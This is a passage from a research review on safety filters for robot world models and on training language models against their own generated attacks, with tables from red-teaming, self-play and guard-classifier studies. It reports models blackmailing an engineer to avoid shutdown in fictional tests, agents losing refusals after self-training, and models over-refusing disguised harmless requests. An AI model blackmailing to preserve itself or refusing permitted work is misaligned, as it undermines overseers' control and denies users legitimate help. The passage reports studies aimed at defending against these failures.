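Cao and Bansal replaced both warning signs with a direct comparison between prediction and observation. At every step, their filter does the following:

1. It compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. It uses the errors so far to set a radius that should contain most future errors.
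3. It predicts the next state and searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of it.
4. It hands control to the fallback policy if this lowest value is not above the threshold.

Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the least favourable direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the robot carries on. If the errors grow and the radius rises to 2, the lowest value drops to 0.1 and the fallback policy takes over. On the slippery road, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

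Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Its target in these experiments was for 20% of steps to be misses, meaning that their error is larger than the radius. Each miss lowers the filter's working error rate by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit on the radius prevents the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter uses this limit as its radius until it has collected some errors.

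Cao and Bansal next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 episodes, of which 1,286 were failures. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then deliberately made the predictions worse, by changing the model's time step or by feeding it camera images that were two or four steps old. The new filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but often because the arm stalled. Its ensemble flagged states as unfamiliar so often that the fallback policy kept taking over, whereas on the slippery road the same kind of warning had been too weak.

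The hardware experiment had a Franka arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under the training conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. In the third condition, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of about two thirds of a second. The best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one, and UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold in the run that Cao and Bansal examined closely.

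The new filter's advantage appeared in conditions that Cao and Bansal designed to produce prediction errors, and each comparison rests on 20 recordings. As in the Jenga test, the replayed actions didn't change in response to the filter. The experiments still show that a world model can be wrong without the ensemble or the critic detecting it, and that comparing its predictions with real observations can reveal the error.

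Such a comparison can only find errors that have already happened. On a slippery road, the car gets a warning because it speeds up before it reaches the obstacle. A robot approaching a pit gets no warning, because its predictions are correct on every cell of ordinary floor. The radius is therefore small when the robot reaches the edge, and the first large error occurs when it falls. The search for the lowest value also uses the original safety value, so if that value is high everywhere in the purple rectangle, checking neighbouring states inside it won't reveal a danger. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and without a formal guarantee of safety.

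### What conformal calibration guarantees

All these filters need thresholds, which their designers set with conformal calibration, a method that uses held-out examples to give a guarantee about new ones. For the block task, UNISafe used 100 recorded episodes held out of training. For each episode, it found the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps stayed below. It sorted these 100 numbers and took the 96th smallest as its threshold, ε. If a new episode comes from the same source as the other 100, its number is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 96/101 chance, or just over 95%, of falling in the first 96.

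The argument needs no assumption about how good the world model or the ensemble is. But it guarantees only a limit on false alarms, meaning how often the filter mistakes a familiar episode for an unfamiliar one. It gives no limit on missed dangers, because the developer would need a representative sample of unfamiliar situations to set one, and by definition no such sample exists.

The adaptive methods instead guarantee a limit on how often their bounds fail. ACoFi limits the long-run share of steps on which the critic's next value falls below the bound that the filter computed. It does not guarantee that the fallback policy is safe. Huriot and colleagues tried limits from 10% to 50% in the experiment described above, and used 20% in a simpler one with a car that could only steer. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their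 settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 30% of steps plus a start-up allowance, and it holds for at least 95% of episodes. With their settings for the real arm, the limit is 45% plus the allowance, and it holds for at least 75% of episodes. The allowance is 17 divided by the number of steps, which adds 17 percentage points in a 100-step episode.

These percentages are too loose to serve as safety guarantees, and they apply to averages over time. An accident takes only a few steps, so a filter could stay within its limit even if all its misses occurred in the second before a collision.

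Cao and Bansal's theorem also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new episode could swap places with any calibration episode without changing their joint probability. Filtering can break this assumption. Suppose the calibration episodes show an arm that moves towards a vase and either passes it or knocks it over. With the filter on, the arm stops halfway and pulls back, a movement that may not appear in any calibration episode. The ranking argument then fails in the episodes where the filter acts. Collecting calibration episodes with the filter on would help, but changing the threshold would then change the episodes again.

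In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated their filters on dangerous actions instead, which limits how often a filter misses one. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a maze with a movable block. An action is dangerous if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards. The researchers took one dangerous action from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold so that the filter would accept a new one at most 2% of the time. The filters learned from recorded actions, so the world model supplied only the latent state.

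The filter that used the world model's latent state met the target, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The camera images showed the block clearly, but the world model's encoder had left it out of the latent state because nothing in its training required it to keep that information. The average guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Most hazards were collisions with walls, which the filter could predict from the ball's position and speed, and these brought the average down to 1.8%.

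Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little, and the filter still accepted 12% of block hazards. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels reduced that to 3%. Calibration can make the filter refuse more, but it can't fix this fault because no later stage of a filter can recover information the encoder discarded.

The calibration hazards came from random actions, but in use a planner searches for good actions. The 2% figure therefore covers only a robot that moves at random. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's actions for later work.

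### What caution costs

At the 2% level, the filter on the world model's latent state refused 30% of safe actions, and the one with the separate encoder refused 16%. Tightening the limit on the latent-state filter from 5% of hazards to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions it refused from 20% to 67%.

Mootz and colleagues then let a planner steer the ball to a goal with each filter in place. The filter braked whenever it refused an action, and an episode counted as stalled if the ball had reached neither the goal nor an obstacle after 60 actions:

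| Filter | Goals reached | Stalled | Touched a wall | Touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns count only the 109 episodes in which the goal was within reach, and the last two count all 150. The first two filters prevented nearly all contacts, but mostly by stopping the ball. The separate encoder gave almost the same result as a filter with access to the true state, but with a few more wall contacts. These results come from one maze and one world model.

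Other filters also hinder the task. In the experiment by Huriot and colleagues with 1,000-step runs, the unfiltered car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run, and the filtered cars reached between 0.8 and 1.3. UNISafe left 28% of the diffusion policy's block episodes unfinished. A simpler measure of disagreement, which didn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge, also left 28% unfinished with the Dreamer policy. It reduced failures to 18%, slightly below UNISafe's 20%, but successes fell to 54%, lower than with no filter, so comparing the two filters by failure rate alone would be misleading.

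Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, because nothing has broken and the robot can try again. This is true of an arm beside a vase but less true of a car that stops in traffic. An operator whose robot stalls on most jobs also has a strong reason to loosen the filter's threshold. Some of the stalling comes from the task policy, which never learned to continue after a fallback policy has moved the arm. Training the task policy with the filter switched on might reduce the stalling without making the filter less strict.

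Seo and colleagues added a rule that makes the robot stop and ask for human help when even the fallback action leads to high disagreement. In demonstrations with the Jenga tower, the robot continued when the target block had a different colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. The rule is sensible for changes that the ensemble can detect, but it would not have stopped the car on the slippery road, where disagreement stayed low until the crash.

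## Experiments on language models trained on their own attacks and refusals

False predictions matter less for language models than for robots, because the defender's answers are its real behaviour. The attacks the generator writes and how far the learned refusals generalize to other requests matter more. Three failures recur in the experiments: attacks converge on one style, refusals depend on the surface form of a request, and models refuse harmless requests.

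### Model-written attacks, labels and repairs

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to find failures but not to repair them. They had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions, then posed them to a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller Gopher model, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

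The classifier labeled 36% of the questions from paid human attackers as offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different failures.

Anthropic added a revision step the same year. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave an assistant trained only to be helpful 182,831 requests meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them during the experiments described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), and a pretrained model wrote the rest. The assistant answered each request, criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, and revised it. It made four revisions per request, and the researchers then trained a new model on the results.

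In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. These choices replaced human labels for harm, though people still labelled helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on these labels used another 491,142 model-written attacks, so models had now written about 94% of all the harmful requests. Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and rated them less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. All the models in that comparison had trained on the same requests, so the result is evidence for machine-made labels rather than for machine-written attacks.

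*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) repeated the process of attacking and repairing a model over four rounds. The attacker and defender started from the same model with 65 billion parameters, and people supplied about 1,700 initial attacks. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on attacks that had worked, and the defender answered them. Two reward models, trained to imitate human preferences, scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The defender then trained on its own answers that scored well on both, and the attacker trained on the attacks that had drawn unsafe answers.

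The researchers then tested the defender on human-written attacks held out from training. The safety reward model, which had also selected the training data, flagged violations in 31.4% of answers before the four rounds and 4.8% after them, a reduction of about 85%. Human annotators found violations in 17.2% of answers before and 8.0% after, a smaller reduction of about 54%.

Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of new attacks still worked, too few to train on. Annotators still found violations in 8% of answers to the held-out attacks, so a shortage of successful generated attacks doesn't show that a defender is safe. They found violations in 4.2% of answers from Llama 2-Chat, a model of similar size whose developers had used large numbers of human-written attacks.

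### One model as attacker and defender

In MART, each side trains against a fixed batch from the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes this delay with a method called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles and learns from each batch of games as soon as it has played them.

Each game starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed to make it harder to judge while keeping its intent. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Each role first writes out reasoning that the other never sees. A guard classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

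The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker gets the same amounts with the sign reversed. If both rewards have a size of 1, the defender's totals are:

| Request | Answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
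| Harmless | Harmless help | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker can therefore win by provoking either a harmful answer or a needless refusal, but a harmful answer reduces the defender's reward more. If the defender judges that a request is harmful with probability p, its expected reward is 2p for refusing and 2 − 4p for helping. Refusing has the higher expected reward when p is above one third, so maximizing the reward involves some over-refusal.

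Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless, so the defender couldn't do well by refusing everything. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged. The attacker earned an extra reward when a rewritten request kept the seed's harmful or harmless label. In the main version, the model also trained on 30,000 ordinary answers generated by the original model, to preserve its conversational ability.

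Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither role can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose some prompt still drew a harmful answer. The attacker could get the best possible result by always sending that prompt, so at equilibrium it must already be getting that result. But then the defender could gain by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

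The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. It covers only prompts that the attacker can send, and a "safe" answer means one that the grader accepts. The trained attacker rewrites seeds from one dataset, and the defender trains on those rewrites.

### Self-play compared with fixed requests

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of requests. The table gives results in percent for two of their five models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both trained versions include the extra conversation data.

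| | Qwen, original | Qwen, fixed requests | Qwen, self-play | Llama, original | Llama, fixed requests | Llama, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, disguised as attacks | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
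| Harmless requests answered, plain | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Wins against a stronger model in a test of conversation | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 21.4 |

Self-play halved the attack success rate on Qwen and cut it by 44% to 68% on Llama. Training on fixed requests achieved most of this reduction without an attacker. Self-play had its clearest advantage on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seeds. On the other two sets of attacks, Llama did slightly better when trained on fixed requests.

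The comparison also favours self-play in two ways. Self-play produced 50% more training examples, and the fixed requests appear to have been the plain seeds, with no disguise. A fixed set of disguised attacks would have been a stronger baseline. Without one, the experiment can't separate the benefit of an attacker that adapts from the benefit of training on any disguised requests.

The training had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen stayed at 78.9% and Llama fell from 68.0% to 67.6%. The ability to follow detailed instructions declined more. The share of prompts on which the model met every requirement fell from 80.4% to 74.3% for Qwen and from 77.3% to 69.3% for Llama. Training on fixed requests led to similar losses, so the attacker probably did not cause them. The conversation data mattered a great deal. Without it, Qwen's win rate after self-play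 was only 21.0%.

### Attacks that converge on one style

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by trying anything new once it has found something that works. Perez and colleagues saw this when they trained their question-writing model with reinforcement learning. The share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A chatbot trained on those questions would have practiced mostly against one weakness. When the training optimized less strongly for success, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by human attackers.

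Liu and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. GPT-4o sorted about 250 of the attacker's attacks into a published list of 35 tactics, and 86.3% fell under a single tactic. Under self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. The lower share fits the design, since a tactic used often stops working once the defender learns to resist it.

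The attacker trained alone had a spread of tactics equivalent to using 1.9 tactics equally often, compared with 4.6 for self-play. But five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacks, so a defender trained on those attacks would see almost no examples of the other 30.

The gain also looks smaller when the untrained model is the baseline. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of the attacker trained alone. But they were only about 4% more varied than the untrained model's attacks on the one Llama model for which Liu and colleagues report the comparison. Self-play seems mainly to prevent a loss of variety. Liu and colleagues also argue that the self-play attacks are new because the untrained model predicts their wording much less well than the wording of its own attacks. This is weak evidence, because a model usually predicts its own writing best.

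An attacker's safety training can narrow the data as well. When Llama was the attacker, it refused to write 25% of the attacks that Liu and colleagues sampled, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. In one run, Llama refused to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. If refusals are most common for the most harmful seeds, the defender gets the least practice against the attacks it most needs to handle. The study doesn't break refusals down by topic. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by using a pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse.

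Human choices at the start also limit the range of attacks. Ge and colleagues taught their attacker to imitate an example's topic and style, which did little to encourage attacks outside the categories in the original 1,700. The grader can limit the range too. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that an attacker might learn to provoke only profanity even when its grader can detect many other harms. They gave their attacker a written goal for each attack and a scoring guide made for that goal. After training, it succeeded more often than the original model, including on goals it hadn't been trained on. They didn't train a defender on the attacks, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

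### Refusals tied to surface form

A defender may learn to recognise the form of generated attacks instead of their content. Ge and colleagues saw this with an automated search method that produces ungrammatical, easily recognised attacks. These attacks were the most successful in the first round but lost most of their effect once the defender had trained on them. The defender had improved only modestly against attacks in ordinary language. Ge and colleagues' explanation is that the defender recognised the generated attacks by their strange form.

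On all four tests with disguised attacks, the version of Llama trained by self-play without private reasoning had the lowest attack success rate of any variant, including 2.4% on WildJailbreak. But it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that were disguised as attacks, compared with 98.5% of plain harmless ones. It had apparently learned to refuse disguised requests whatever they asked for. A developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen this model as the safest.

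The defender can also start to repeat its own wording. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their models harsh or caused them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. They got better results by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by limiting how strongly a single label could favour one answer over another.

These results are indirect. A direct test would reword each training attack without changing what it asks for and check whether the defender still refuses. It would also include harmless requests that use the attacks' original wording.

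### Over-refusal

Human labels can cause over-refusal as easily as generated data can. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Constitutional AI almost eliminated this behaviour. However, the crowdworkers who judged the newer assistant were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless. This probably lowered the older assistant's harmlessness score, so part of Constitutional AI's measured advantage comes from the change in judging criteria.

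MART kept over-refusal down by discarding safe answers with low helpfulness scores. Bare refusals usually scored too low to be kept, so the defender learned more from answers that declined the harmful part and offered something useful. Even so, helpfulness on ordinary questions fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds.

Over-refusal was worse when Liu and colleagues used self-play to train a copy of Llama whose refusals had been removed. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the share of disguised harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%. Training on fixed requests instead left that share at 89.4% but stopped fewer attacks.

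Testing only one kind of harmless request can miss the problem. The Llama model without private reasoning did fine on plain harmless requests but badly on disguised ones. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival method, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. With this method, Llama showed the opposite pattern, answering 82.4% of the disguised harmless requests but only 0.4% of the plain ones. The plain requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

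### Other languages and long conversations

Most of the attacks in these experiments are single messages in English. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, automatically attacked models in conversations in several languages. They found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in single English messages. This comparison changes both the language and the length of the conversation, and it doesn't isolate refusals learned from generated prompts. To isolate those, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same generated attacks, one in English only and the other in several languages, and then attack both in each language.

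For long conversations, Liu and colleagues' tests with live attackers are more informative, because the defender is known to have trained on single messages. PAIR, an automated attacker that keeps revising a single message, succeeded 39–51% less often against the three Qwen models after self-play. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, succeeded only 9–30% less often:

| Attack success | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
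|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, before | 29.7% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| PAIR, after | 14.8% | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming, before | 88% | 88% | 76% |
| X-Teaming, after | 62% | 80% | 66% |

The refusals carried over only partly to conversations. The test used 50 forbidden requests, so the improvement on the middle model amounts to four requests. X-Teaming also had ten different plans for each request, which makes it a stronger attack regardless of conversation length and may explain some of the gap.

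In long conversations, early mistakes can also lead to later ones. Perez and colleagues generated whole dialogues and found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. A defender trained only on opening messages gets no training in recovering from its own bad answers. *MTSA* (2025) extends MART's rounds of attack and repair to multi-turn dialogues, which at least puts such situations into the training data.

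### Agent tasks and the reasons behind a refusal

An agent that uses tools can do harm without anyone asking it a forbidden question. Padmakumar and colleagues note that most content safety datasets contain few or no examples of the harms that agents can cause, such as leaking private data. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the same gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

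They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. A language model filtered the resulting transcripts to keep only those in which the AI declined, about 10,000 in all. The researchers also generated a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

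| Generated training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the fuller reasoning by giving Claude an extra instruction, such as to value honesty and openness, while it wrote the answers. They removed the instruction before training. Claude always declined in both datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from how it explained itself.

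Training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The advice dataset, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases, gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. Training on test-like cases also hides the wider problem, because the test no longer works as a warning sign.

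Making the dataset about advice was not enough on its own. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer while shown the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Constitutional AI's revisions work in a similar way. In both cases, a model shown a written standard produced better examples than it ordinarily would have, and training then made the better behaviour the default.

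Training on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well also cut blackmail, from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training and varied the background instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly faster. This suggests that some of Claude's refusals had depended on the conversation looking like a chat.

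The evidence comes from one company and mostly from two sizes of model, and automated audits can miss problems. Kutasov and colleagues also compare two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

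### Safety loss when a model trains on its own work

Refusals can also weaken when a model trains on its own output for a different purpose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) used two methods to train three small models to reason better on problems the models generated themselves. At the start, the models refused 96–99% of 520 plainly harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15–20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and were about 70–75% after 500.

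None of that training involved harmful requests. The reward depended only on solving problems, so it did nothing to preserve the refusals as the weights changed. This differs from model collapse, in which the generated data becomes narrower.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety declined in every model they tested after training on self-generated coding or planning tasks. In the two models they followed over 200 steps, safety fell gradually throughout. Some of their models were base models with little safety training to lose, so the results from models that had already learned to refuse are more relevant. One of these, an agent that operates a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites. After training on tasks chosen from its own recent failures, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

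A model can start refusing fewer harmful requests even when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect written strategies from its past tasks and consult them later. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Attack success rose less than refusals fell because many of the attempts that the agent no longer refused didn't produce working harmful code, so the refusal rate alone would have overstated the damage.

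*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compares updating agents' weights with only adding to their memory, over 20 rounds and using agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model. It reports that attack success rose steadily with weight updates and more slowly with memory alone, but that truthfulness declined more sharply with memory alone.

Attack success fell over MART's four rounds and over Liu and colleagues' 200 steps of self-play, so these experiments don't show that a model loses its refusals by training repeatedly on them. However, both loops were short and kept rewarding safe answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although this later stage also targeted harmlessness. It is uncertain how well such benefits would survive long training on mathematics or code.

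To protect refusals during such training, Liu, Fu and Ho identify the internal features that contribute most to refusing, less than 2% of the total, and penalise changes in them while the rest of the model learns. They report that this preserved safety better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of ability. They also prove that if the penalty stays below ε, the average chance of refusing the harmful requests changes by at most a constant times √ε. They found the features using 1,429 existing harmful prompts, so the method protects the refusals that those prompts bring out, and it has no features to protect for kinds of request that the model never learned to refuse.

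## Experiments on classifiers and probes trained on generated text and images

Guard classifiers and probes are separate components, so training them, unlike refusal training, does not change the chatbot. They also take little compute to train, so researchers can build many versions on different data and measure how much the data matters.

### Building a guard classifier

Developers usually build a guard classifier from generated data in five steps:

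1. Write a policy that lists the forbidden categories and defines their limits.
2. Ask a language model for examples on both sides of the line, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
3. Label each example, often simply by what the prompt asked for.
4. Filter out examples whose label looks wrong.
5. Train a small model to predict the labels.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard a deployed chatbot, use much the same method. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller example from Apple, a 300-million-parameter classifier that takes only the user's request as input.

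Experts at Apple defined the risk categories, and human red-teamers wrote seed examples. Language models expanded each category into more specific terms, placed the terms in realistic requests and varied the tone. They were prompted, for example, to write a music request that involved self-harm. They also paraphrased requests from public datasets. The resulting million requests were half safe and half unsafe, and 200,000 of the million were paraphrases.

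An uncensored model wrote the unsafe requests, because ordinary models often refuse to, and a censored model wrote the safe ones. If each model has its own style, a classifier can separate the two classes by style instead of by safety.

Ilin and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning data:

- **By loss.** They added a term to the training objective that spreads out the classifier's errors on individual examples. The examples then form three groups, and the group with the largest errors, which probably contains many wrong labels, is left out.
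- **By similarity.** They kept generated requests that resembled real ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each text).
- **By vote.** Several language models judged each request, and the researchers dropped it if the majority confidently disagreed with its label.

All three methods can also remove correct but unusual examples, which are the ones most likely to fill a blind spot.

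### What a million generated requests added

The table gives F1 scores for the same small model trained on different data. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are unsafe with the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Training data | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | ToxicChat | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
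| With 100,000 generated requests | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| With 500,000 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| With 1 million | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Original data, cleaned by loss | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Best earlier system | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

ToxicChat and WildGuard also supplied training data, so only OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench are outside tests. On OpenAI Moderation, a million generated requests raised the score by only 0.015. Ilin and colleagues suspect that this benchmark includes harms their training data didn't cover, a gap that more requests from the same categories wouldn't fill.

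HarmBench contains only unsafe requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The F1 scores on HarmBench imply that the share of requests caught rose from 73% to 79%, but they don't measure false alarms, which may have risen too. The best earlier system was evidently tested on a version that included safe requests, because it scored below 1 on a related measure, and any classifier would score 1 on that measure if all the requests were unsafe. The comparison with that system is therefore unfair, and it also involves a different model and different training data.

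The first four rows are more informative because they all use the same model, which separates the effect of adding generated data from the effect of model size. But they don't show that the added requests had to be generated, since no version was given the same number of extra real requests. Cleaning the original data, apparently without adding any generated data, worked about as well as adding a million requests, or better.

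Keeping only the generated requests that resembled ToxicChat's own validation examples raised the ToxicChat score from 0.55 to 0.77, the largest gain on that benchmark. Some of the gain probably comes from choosing training data that matches the test.

Ilin and colleagues also trained a generator to write requests that the classifier found difficult. They first fine-tuned it on hard examples, leaving out the hardest fifth as probable errors, and retrained the classifier on 10,000 of the generator's requests. F1 rose by between 0.02 and 0.035 on the other three benchmarks but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for the classifier's errors. The generator learned to write unsafe requests when asked for safe ones and the reverse. After two rounds, the ToxicChat score was 0.47. When a request is mislabelled, a classifier that judges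 it correctly is scored as making a large error, so this reward encourages mislabelled requests as much as requests that expose real weaknesses.

### Finding attacks outside the known categories

An attacker can fool a classifier many times without revealing a new kind of harm. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, measured the two separately. They targeted Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, using data with five categories, such as threats and insults. For each category, they gave several generators 25 toxic comments that didn't belong to it. They counted how many generated comments fooled the classifier, fell into the excluded category, or did both.

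Polyjuice, which rewrites sentences with the small language model GPT-2, fooled the classifier with 35–49% of its comments, but only 5–14% belonged to the missing category. Discover-Adapt, which prompts Google's PaLM 2 to name other kinds of toxicity and then rewrite a comment to fit one, reached the missing category more often (14–26%) but fooled the classifier less often. At most 5.4% of any method's comments both fooled the classifier and belonged to the missing category. When PaLM 2 revised comments to make them harder to detect, it fooled the classifier 57% of the time, but none of the comments that fooled it belonged to the missing category.

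These small percentages are imprecise because PaLM 2 also assigned the comments to categories, and it was right only 76–86% of the time on a balanced sample. With so few true cases, its mistakes could make up much of the count. The test also left out any new kind of harm outside the five categories. The models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current attackers.

A more recent attempt worked better but still didn't beat a good description of what was missing from the training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) ran red-teaming loops against probes, each starting from 50 generated conversations and lasting ten rounds. Averaged over four attackers, AUROC rose by 0.12 for probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instruction, by 0.05 for probes that detect high-stakes situations, and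 by less than 0.01 for probes that detect harmful replies. None of the loops reached a higher final AUROC than the best set of conversations written from an ordinary prompt.

Listing the kinds of conversation in the prompt raised the instruction probes' AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. This remedy is simple, but it requires knowing which kinds to list.

### Real and generated pictures

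Image classifiers allow a test in both directions, because some learned from photographs and others from generated pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated art. Three of the researchers labelled them by hand, using 11 categories of unsafe content. The table shows F1 scores on sexual images, the category that most of the classifiers cover:

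| Classifier | Real images | Generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.83 | 0.73 | −0.11 |
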